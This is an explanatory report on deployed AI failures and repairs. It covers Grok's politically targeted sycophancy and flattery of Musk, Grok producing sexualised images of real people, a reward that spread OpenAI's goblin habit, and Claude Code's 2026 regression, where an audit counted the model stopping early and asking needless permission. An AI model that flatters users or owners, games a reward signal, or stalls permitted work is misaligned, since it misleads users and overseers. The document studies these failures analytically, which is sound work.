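A test like the Times' also can't show whether Grok treats liberal and conservative users differently. Timoneda (2026) examined this in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, using 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Because the users were otherwise identical, their politics must have caused any consistent difference in the replies.

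On abortion, Grok 3 adjusted its answers to suit both liberals and conservatives. Its successor, Grok 4.3, still adjusted its answers to suit conservatives but gave liberals centrist ones. It was also more accommodating to conservatives on gun control, a topic those users had not previously mentioned. On climate change, it conceded more to sceptics than any other system did.

Timoneda found that Grok's average position stayed flat between the two versions, so a single bias score would not have shown the change. The change is a form of sycophancy that mainly benefits one group of users, who are unlikely to complain about it. Whether xAI intended it is unclear, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a behaviour comes from training, the prompt or a filter.

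### What happened to the published prompts

After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did publish prompts, and when the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November, only xAI and Anthropic had done so for their frontier systems. xAI's published prompts covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot, a feature that explains posts on X, and text added to requests through the API. When Grok 4 turned out to be searching for Musk's opinions, xAI shared its fixes to the prompt on GitHub, Fortune (2025) reported.

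The system prompt xAI published did not always match the text Grok read, as the July hate speech had shown. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically. Edits would then not have gone unpublished because staff forgot to post them. But automation would have published the July instructions only if it had copied the final text sent to the model, including anything added by other code.

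The institute's list of published prompts also omits several of Grok's personas, including a therapist, a romantic anime character and a conspiracy theorist. Grok's website accidentally exposed their instructions, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. xAI had told the conspiracy theorist to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. xAI intended this behaviour, so it was not a prompt fault, but users could not have learned of the instruction from the published files.

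xAI apparently kept its first promise for about six months. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI (xAI is now part of Musk's company SpaceX) showed that the prompts repository had last changed on 18 November 2025. The company had updated other repositories that same month. xAI very likely changed some prompts during those ten months, since it released at least one new version of Grok in that time. In about April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat systems.

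Even a complete set of prompts would not have shown everything that shapes Grok's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April 2025, two months after xAI had removed the line protecting Musk and Trump. Grok no longer named them as major spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have altered the model through fine-tuning or another method that a prompt would not reveal. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for transparency about such methods too.

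### Review and monitoring

It is harder to check whether xAI kept its promise to review prompt changes. A review might have stopped the May edit. But the July instructions came from other code, and xAI's reviewers may not have known that updating that code would change the prompt. Review also offers little protection against edits like those that followed Musk's complaints, because an employee who checks whether a change is authorised would have to approve one the owner had asked for.

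xAI clearly failed to monitor Grok properly in July. Users in Poland noticed a change overnight, California time, but the bot stayed online for about sixteen hours. A team that was really watching around the clock should have noticed before morning.

Outsiders have seen little sign of improvement since then. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven experts lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F, and the company fell from fourth place to seventh. The report found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI was not among the companies that answered the institute's survey, so it may have safety staff the panel didn't know about. The institute campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and much of the index concerns dangers unrelated to Grok's political replies. But xAI also got an F for current harms, a category that covers how companies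 respond to serious incidents.

### Flattering Musk

In November 2025 Grok began giving its owner, Elon Musk, absurd praise. It rated him smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*. In the fitness case, a user had asked which of the two men was fitter. If that was the whole prompt, it was not adversarial.

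The July repair would not have prevented this, because a chatbot can overrate Musk without consulting his views. xAI had corrected one way that Grok deferred to him, but not others.

Gizmodo linked the flattery to Musk's repeated fixes. That is plausible, especially if xAI had trained Grok on the kinds of answers he preferred, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. Testers could have learned more by asking the same questions about other billionaires. If Grok had also called them fitter than James, the problem would have been that it flattered famous people in general. If it had praised only Musk, testers could have removed the prompt and repeated the questions to see whether the tendency came from the model itself.

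### Grok Build uploads users' files

A fault in July 2026 came from the harness, the software around the model, rather than from Grok's prompt or training. Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload the whole directory where a programmer ran it to the company's cloud storage. Willison describes one person who started it in their home directory and reported that it had taken their passwords, documents and photographs. The fault was at least partly a product decision. xAI acknowledged that during early testing it had kept most users' data by default, and said it had respected the choice of those who switched uploading off.

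Users again found the problem, but this time xAI responded quickly and openly. It stopped keeping data by default on 12 July, promised to delete everything it had already collected, and published the tool's source code by the 15th. Willison found that the old upload functions were still there but appeared to be disabled. So outsiders could check much of the repair, which they could not do with Grok's political answers. They still had to trust xAI to delete the files. The company had also published the code as a single finished version, so outsiders could not trace when or why the upload feature had been added.

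### Sexualised images of real people

Grok's most harmful failure began in December 2025, when xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images. People used the tools to make realistic sexualised images of others without their consent, which caused a worldwide outcry by January. Researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children.

State governments have since sued Musk's companies, beginning with Virginia and Oregon on 23 November 2026. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to attract users and marketing a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," the state's attorney general argued. SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, replied that such images have no place in Grok. It blamed "bad actors"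 for finding ways to misuse the tool and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

New Mexico sued on 1 December. In one example from its complaint, a person posts a photograph of themselves or their child on X. Another user replies by asking Grok to put the person pictured in a transparent bikini, and Grok posts what looks like a real nude photograph. The state alleges that this happens "no matter how young that individual is", according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026).

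If that example is accurate, it weakens the company's defence, because the user simply asks, without having to get round any safeguard. People who make such images are misusing Grok, and SpaceXSI is right that many are committing crimes. The company's explanation fits better where users worked hard to defeat Grok's safeguards, as some probably did. But where a one-line request was enough, the main fault was xAI's decision to release the tool without a safeguard that would refuse it.

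If the tool does what its maker built and advertised it to do, restoring an old prompt or blocking a trick won't help, and the company has to give up part of the product. It could stop Grok from editing photographs of real people, or check every finished image before posting it. Either change would make the tool less attractive to some paying customers, and the images people had already saved and shared would remain.

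It is also unclear whether the company's tighter protections worked. New Mexico's complaint describes the bikini request in the present tense, almost a year after the scandal began. If Grok still produces nude images, the fix failed, but the complaint may be describing what Grok did earlier. SpaceXSI's statement included no test results to show which is true.

New Mexico also alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the companies that Grok was prone to generating such material. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement gives no dates for these warnings. If they came before December 2025, xAI, like Microsoft with its Indian testers, would have had evidence of the fault and launched anyway, while later warnings would suggest that it was slow to correct the fault. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

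The dates could also matter legally, because New Mexico is seeking a $5,000 penalty for each wilful violation of its consumer law. The state has mentioned dozens of images. If a court counted fifty of them as one violation each, the penalty would be $250,000, which is very little for companies of this size. The state also wants the court to ban the practices permanently and make the defendants give up profits, which could cost them more. It has named Musk personally as a defendant.

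## Why did OpenAI's models keep mentioning goblins after the habit was noticed?

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to talk about goblins, but the habit grew over several releases and came back after the company withdrew what looked like its source. GPT-5.5 gave one user "an even shorter goblin version" of an answer, according to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026). The habit did no serious harm, unlike Grok's images. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, so OpenAI could follow the habit through training more closely than it could follow something like flattery.

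### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed. A large percentage rise in a rare word often means little; for example, going from 4 to 11 mentions in every 100,000 answers would be a 175% rise.

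With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that many of the mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. It withdrew Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause.

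Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. They added a line to Codex's instructions telling the model never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's question clearly called for them (Willison, 2026). The public found the line in late April, when OpenAI posted the instructions on GitHub. It appeared twice in more than 3,500 words, according to TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). When a user reported that GPT-5.5 had mentioned a "perf gremlin", an OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry." The company published its explanation on 29 April, more than five months after the first count.

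### How OpenAI found the cause

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. All the other personalities together, including the default, accounted for 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions. The rate under Nerdy was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

If a million responses mentioned goblins 3,000 times, about 2,000 of those mentions would be in the 25,000 Nerdy responses, or 8 per hundred responses. The other 975,000 responses would have about 1,000 mentions, or one per thousand.

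That ratio made a general internet fashion an unlikely explanation, but it didn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", which might have led to a few mentions of goblins by itself. People who chose Nerdy may also have talked more about fantasy games. But the mentions seemed to increase with each new model, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to adopt a personality.

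OpenAI staff used Codex to help compare answers that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that used either creature word.

This is good evidence that the reward encouraged goblins, though perhaps only indirectly. Answers with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Staff could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again. OpenAI's account mentions no such test, nor an ablation in which it trained the same model without the Nerdy reward. The distinction matters for the repair, because a reward for whimsy in general would leave plenty of room for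 other creatures after a ban on goblins. OpenAI did find raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

Outsiders had little chance of working out the cause. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on LessWrong, describes asking five GPT models questions such as "Creature that starts with G", ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post's author took this as evidence against training on human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes led the models to mention goblins.

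The test probably missed the habit for two reasons. It used a high reasoning setting, whereas Techflie reported that the model-comparison site Arena found GPT-5.5's increase most noticeable without high reasoning. Ten attempts were also far too few. If a word appears in one response in a thousand, the chance of seeing it in ten responses is about 1%. One commenter on the post got goblins every other turn after asking GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and telling it they liked the goblins.

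### How the habit spread

OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same weights with or without the prompt, so training that makes "goblin" more likely after a Nerdy prompt also makes it more likely elsewhere, unless the model learns to treat that prompt as a special case.

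The rate of goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt and still be much higher with it. For example, the rate might grow from 2% to 8% with the prompt and from 0.025% to 0.1% without it. But responses without the prompt outnumbered those with it by 39 to 1, so they produced a third of all goblin mentions despite their low rate.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the problem with two small open models. They trained copies on answers containing the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy, and counted how often the word appeared under the other prompts. They repeated this with three other behaviours, including sycophancy. A habit usually spread further when the training prompt's persona was close to the model's default one, as measured by the model's internal activity. One model trained under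 "You are a helpful assistant" used "goblin" in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under the others.

When the small models were trained to say "goblin" under a prompt describing a playful mentor, much as Nerdy's did, they said it about 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. This seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, but a later experiment suggests how the habit could have spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. A model was first trained to say "goblin" with no system prompt, then trained to be sycophantic under various personas. Its sycophancy averaged 7.4 points higher under the training persona than under other prompts, compared with 20.7 points higher without the goblin training. The earlier training with no system prompt had made a later, unrelated habit spread more widely. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, so something similar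 may have happened to them. The parallel is loose, because the small models imitated examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward.

The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, where developers often use a model's answers as examples because they are cheaper than human writing. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The reward had made the model mention goblins more often, some of those answers had become fine-tuning examples, and training on them made the model even more likely to mention goblins.

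An example with invented numbers shows how this could build up. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the scoring system makes developers twice as likely to keep those answers for training the next model. If each model mentions goblins as often as its training examples do, the next one will mention them in 2 answers per 1,000, and after four rounds the rate will be about 16 per 1,000. If the developers then remove the preference for goblins, the rate will stay there instead of falling, because the training examples still contain goblins.

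Other research also suggests that copying alone does not usually make a habit grow. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Roe and others in which researchers repeatedly fine-tuned models on generated text. The seven traits they studied mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

### Why restoring an old model would not have worked

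OpenAI could undo much of GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 by restoring the previous model, which predated the new thumbs-up reward. The goblin habit was harder to undo this way because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 both had it, and it may have begun even earlier. Returning to a model without the habit would have meant losing months of other improvements.

A rollback also leaves the training data as it was. If OpenAI had put an older model back into ChatGPT but trained the next model on the same examples, that model would have learned to mention goblins too. OpenAI therefore needed to change the reward and the data, and then train a new model.

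| What OpenAI did | What it changed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew Nerdy | Removed the setting behind two-thirds of goblin mentions | The habit in the model's weights |
| Removed the reward that favoured goblins | Stopped encouraging them in later training | Existing models and existing examples |
| Filtered creature words out of the training data | Gave later models fewer goblins to copy | GPT-5.5, which was already in training |
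| Told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures | Reduced mentions in Codex | The habit wherever GPT-5.5 ran without that instruction |

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free". Removing the instruction would bring the goblins back only if the habit were still in the model's weights. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, had already assumed from the instruction alone that GPT-5.5 would otherwise mention goblins a lot, because system prompts are usually kept as short as possible.

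### Can a word filter remove a habit?

Filtering creature words out of the training data is a more thorough fix than instructing the model not to use them, but it may not remove the habit entirely. Researchers have found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning.

Vo and colleagues followed one such trait through ten generations of a small model. They trained the first model to prefer owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output containing anything but digits, spaces and simple punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next one. When asked to choose an animal, the first copies named the owl in 55.6% of their answers, and the tenth generation still did so in 21.1%. The original model never named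 it in 300 attempts.

The tenth generation stopped naming owls when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction. When the researchers added that difference at high strength to the original model, it named owls in about 19% of its answers on average, even without the system prompt. A developer who checks for goblins under only one prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that the habit is gone.

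Other work from October 2026 suggests that the effect is not limited to lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for animals passed between models in eight new kinds of task, even though the researchers had used fixed rules and another language model to remove references to the trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), models often also picked up related traits. If that happened in OpenAI's data, a filter for particular creatures might miss a more general tendency toward whimsy.

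It is uncertain whether any of this applies to OpenAI's models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Vo and colleagues, who used low-rank training themselves, report that the study found the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. Transfer through number sequences has also mostly failed between models that didn't start from the same or a closely matched base. Subliminal learning isn't needed to explain GPT-5.5's habit, since its training examples mentioned goblins openly. It would matter only if the habit survived in models trained on the filtered data.

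### Did OpenAI repair the cause?

OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools to audit models' behaviour and fix problems "at their root". Critics called the repair superficial and said OpenAI understood its own reinforcement learning poorly. In Northeastern University's *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), Christoph Riedl also blamed the way developers reward AI models for certain behaviours. The article presents the goblins as a sign of a systemic problem.

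The critics are too harsh about the repair. The instruction in Codex was only a patch, but removing the reward and cleaning the data dealt with causes. Their criticism of the training is stronger. OpenAI had been rewarding mentions of goblins without knowing it, and did not identify the reward responsible until months after it first counted the words. Even that was easier than usual, because the words were so odd that employees kept noticing and reporting them. If a reward made a model slightly too confident, or slightly kinder to one political party, there would be no such word to search for. But OpenAI had little reason to hurry over a harmless tic, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly it would trace a dangerous fault.

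Developers may be able to keep such habits from spreading in the first place. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the model answers under its default prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $s_0$ is the default prompt, $x$ is a user's question, $f_0$ is the model before training and $f_\theta$ is the model during training. The last term measures how much the two models' answers differ. In the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%. The penalty would have been most useful before the goblins spread, because if $f_0$ already had the habit, the penalty would help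 to preserve it.

OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin counts for the models it trained after its own repair, so it is unclear whether the repair worked. Users have since reported a different tic. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described ChatGPT swearing unprompted in a chat about a television series, which the writer's colleagues and people in two Reddit threads had also noticed it doing. The writer had already typed "God damn" in that chat, so ChatGPT may have been matching the tone. OpenAI could check whether swearing has increased by counting swear words before and after each update, as it did with goblins.

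## Why did it take weeks to confirm that Claude Code had got worse?

OpenAI's staff could count mentions of goblins, but programmers who complained about Claude Code in March 2026 had no odd word to count. Anthropic's coding tool had mainly become less competent. It forgot why it had made a change, repeated itself and chose strange tools, but it did not threaten or flatter anyone. The episode is still relevant to alignment as a process, because that process relies on users to report faults. Users noticed Grok's hate speech within hours and GPT-4o's flattery within days, and a few screenshots were enough to show that something was wrong. A single reply from Claude Code could not show that the tool had got worse, and Anthropic published its explanation 50 days after the first change that caused the trouble.

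### Three changes in six weeks

In its postmortem of 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The models' weights and the API did not change.

| Change | Reached users | Ended | Days | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
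| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Users of all three current models |

With the first change, the company deliberately gave up a little quality for speed. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so the company made medium effort the default and told users why in a message inside the tool. When people complained, it added notices explaining how to switch back, but most users stayed on medium.

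The second change was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation and sends it back with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. Anthropic's servers store a processed copy of recent conversations to avoid processing everything again. That copy is gone once a session has been idle for an hour, so Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once at that point to shorten the conversation. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of it.

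Suppose Claude had worked out that it must not rename a function because another program relied on the name. Two turns later, it could still see the code but not the reason, and might rename the function. The constant deletions also made the servers' saved copies useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The third change was a line in the system prompt that told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy, although the company says the wordiness also makes the model better at hard problems. Several weeks of internal tests had found no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran ablations with a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one test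 out of many could be chance, but that is less likely when it occurs with both models. Anthropic removed the line immediately.

### Why the complaints looked like noise

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the normal variation in user feedback. The overlap between the faults made this harder. Until 26 March, the only fault was the lower effort setting. For the next twelve days, some users also had a second fault, which made Claude forgetful after a session had been left idle. Claude Code had none of the three faults from 10 to 16 April, when the length limit began. Two programmers comparing notes on the same day could disagree about whether anything had changed if one of them never left a session idle.

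A bug that affects only some sessions can be hard to detect in overall figures. Suppose users are normally dissatisfied with 5% of sessions, and a bug doubles that rate to 10%, but only in sessions resumed after a break, which make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate rises to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with an ordinary statistical test, a company would need about 31,000 sessions from before the change and as many from after it. If it looked only at resumed sessions, it would need about 430 from each period, but it wouldn't know to look there until its investigation had shown that the break mattered.

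The dates of complaints were also a poor guide to when the faults were present. When Fortune (2026) reported on the backlash on 14 April, Anthropic had already fixed the first two faults and had not yet introduced the third. People were probably still describing what they had seen in earlier weeks. Some may also have read that the tool was getting worse, and so looked harder for mistakes and blamed bad answers on the decline.

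Anthropic's staff did not see the problem at first because many were using a different version of Claude Code, built for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the tool displayed Claude's thinking, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public versions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

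Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. That suggests a better reviewer could have prevented the problem, but Anthropic did not release Opus 4.7 until six days after fixing the bug.

### What users contributed

Some of the reports that helped Anthropic came through Claude Code's /feedback command, and others were examples users posted online. A reproducible example is much more useful than another complaint that Claude feels less intelligent, because an engineer can run the example on the old and new versions and compare the results.

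The most detailed public complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip company AMD. In early April, Laurenzo posted an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to Claw Times. On average, Claude had gone from reading code 6.6 times before an edit to reading it twice. Laurenzo's team also ran an automatic check for Claude avoiding responsibility, stopping too early or asking for needless permission. It flagged nothing before 8 March, then an average of ten cases a day until the end of the month.

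Counts like these are useful because nobody has to judge how intelligent an answer feels. The jump on 8 March also fits the first change, four days earlier, since a model told to think less may well read less before it acts. But PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Anthropic had introduced Opus 4.6 that month, so part of what Laurenzo saw may have been the new model. The audit also covered only one team, whose work may have become harder in the meantime. Claude wrote the attached report and argued in it that Claude was both thinking less and showing less of its thinking, which are hard to tell apart from the outside. Rerunning January's tasks on the old and new versions would have been a stronger test.

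Other outside measurements were less helpful. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That is much larger than Anthropic's 3%, but the two figures measure different things. Veracode, another security firm, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This small difference between two models is little evidence of whether Claude Code had declined in March.

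Anthropic's early replies made some users trust it less. According to Nolan, the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said it had made some of the changes to benefit users. Many users suspected that it was saving scarce computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied this. The suspicion was reasonable, because all three changes would have reduced computation if they had worked as planned. They would also have given users faster replies and let them work longer before reaching their usage limits, so the changes alone don't show Anthropic's motive.

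The complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems", as Willison (2026) put it. But users can also report a decline that hasn't happened. After the postmortem, when Anthropic had already fixed all three faults, one customer told the company that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days. That customer may have found a fourth fault, or may just have had a run of poor results by chance.

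### Would the safeguards promised in 2025 have helped?

Anthropic had faced a similar complaint in April 2024, when users said that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that he could not see "anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). His reply covered the weights and the software that ran them at the time, but in August 2025 the software went wrong.

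Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped much as the later ones did. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% at its peak on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had consistently bad results while others saw no problem. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

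The other two bugs began around 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third bug was in an approximate method that servers used to save time when picking the most likely next tokens, and it sometimes dropped the most likely one. A workaround from the previous December had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

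Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but the company had no good way to connect online reports with recent changes to its servers. Anthropic fixed the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

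The company then promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems that serve the public, and better tools for investigating user feedback. Those measures suited the 2025 bugs but would probably have caught at most one of the three faults in 2026.

More sensitive tests would not have prevented the lower effort setting, because Anthropic had already measured the loss and accepted it. Continuous testing would have caught the caching bug only if the test had used Claude Code itself, left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it for several turns. Testing the servers alone would not have revealed it. The length limit was the problem that better tests were most likely to catch, since a broader set of tests did reveal the drop in quality, but Anthropic ran that set only after users had complained.

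The caching bug lasted half as long as the misrouting, perhaps partly because of better tools for handling feedback. But the two faults were so different that the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

The promises Anthropic made in April 2026 fit the newer faults more closely. It said that more of its staff would use exactly the public version of Claude Code, which should expose bugs that internal experiments hide. It would also run broad tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt, and continue its ablations. These steps would probably have caught the length limit. The list does not include a test of sessions resumed after a break, so catching a similar bug might still depend on an employee happening to resume a session after a long break.

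### Had GPT-4 got worse in 2023?

Outsiders have even less information than a developer's own engineers. In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had declined, while OpenAI denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking each whether 1,000 numbers were prime and telling it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning and just answered yes or no. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

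An earlier version of the paper had tested only 500 numbers, all of them prime. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a model could get full marks on that test by always answering "prime" and none by always answering "composite" (not prime). They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Even when the March version listed the divisors to check, it usually didn't check them. They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but it had not lost an ability, because neither version could really do the task.

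They made a similar objection to the paper's results on programming. Chen and colleagues had tested whether each reply would run as a program exactly as written. The June version often added text around the code, which made the reply fail the test even if the code was correct.

The later version of the paper, which reported the drop from 84.0% to 51.1%, included 500 composite numbers, but this does not refute the objection. Chen and colleagues drew these at random from 1,000 to 20,000, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen difficult composites with no factor below 30. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. The March model could therefore do well on those by spotting an easy divisor and still guess "prime" for the hard ones. The June model called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which scores about 50% when half of them are composite.

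Both sides were partly right. The results do not show that GPT-4 had lost mathematical ability, and James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether such a model is getting better or worse. But a prompt that used to produce careful reasoning had stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can break a product built on the model, and that users will find little comfort in hearing that the ability is still there if they can find a new way to bring it out.

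In March 2026, the model in Claude Code could still do its best work, and anyone could restore high effort with one command. Most people did not, so the tool they used was worse.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

A study that compares two versions also needs to report the smallest difference it could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews several studies of released models, including Chen and colleagues' and the Princeton-led audit of ChatGPT, and finds that none of them reports this. Researchers have since developed methods that test only whether a model has changed at all.

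Some methods compare ordinary text. *You've Changed* (2025) recommends collecting answers to the same prompts at different times and applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The method can also detect a change in the mix of models a service uses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers companies that might secretly serve a compressed copy of an open model to save money. It warns that a dishonest company could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so a good test has to look like normal use.

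Asking enough questions can be expensive, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests in each of two periods and calculate

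$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens. To see whether $S$ is larger than chance would explain, they shuffle the requests between the two periods many times and recalculate it.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore presents a method that needs only the reply. The method is to find short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. On these prompts, the model's answer varies between the two even with the randomness setting at zero. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same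 answer.

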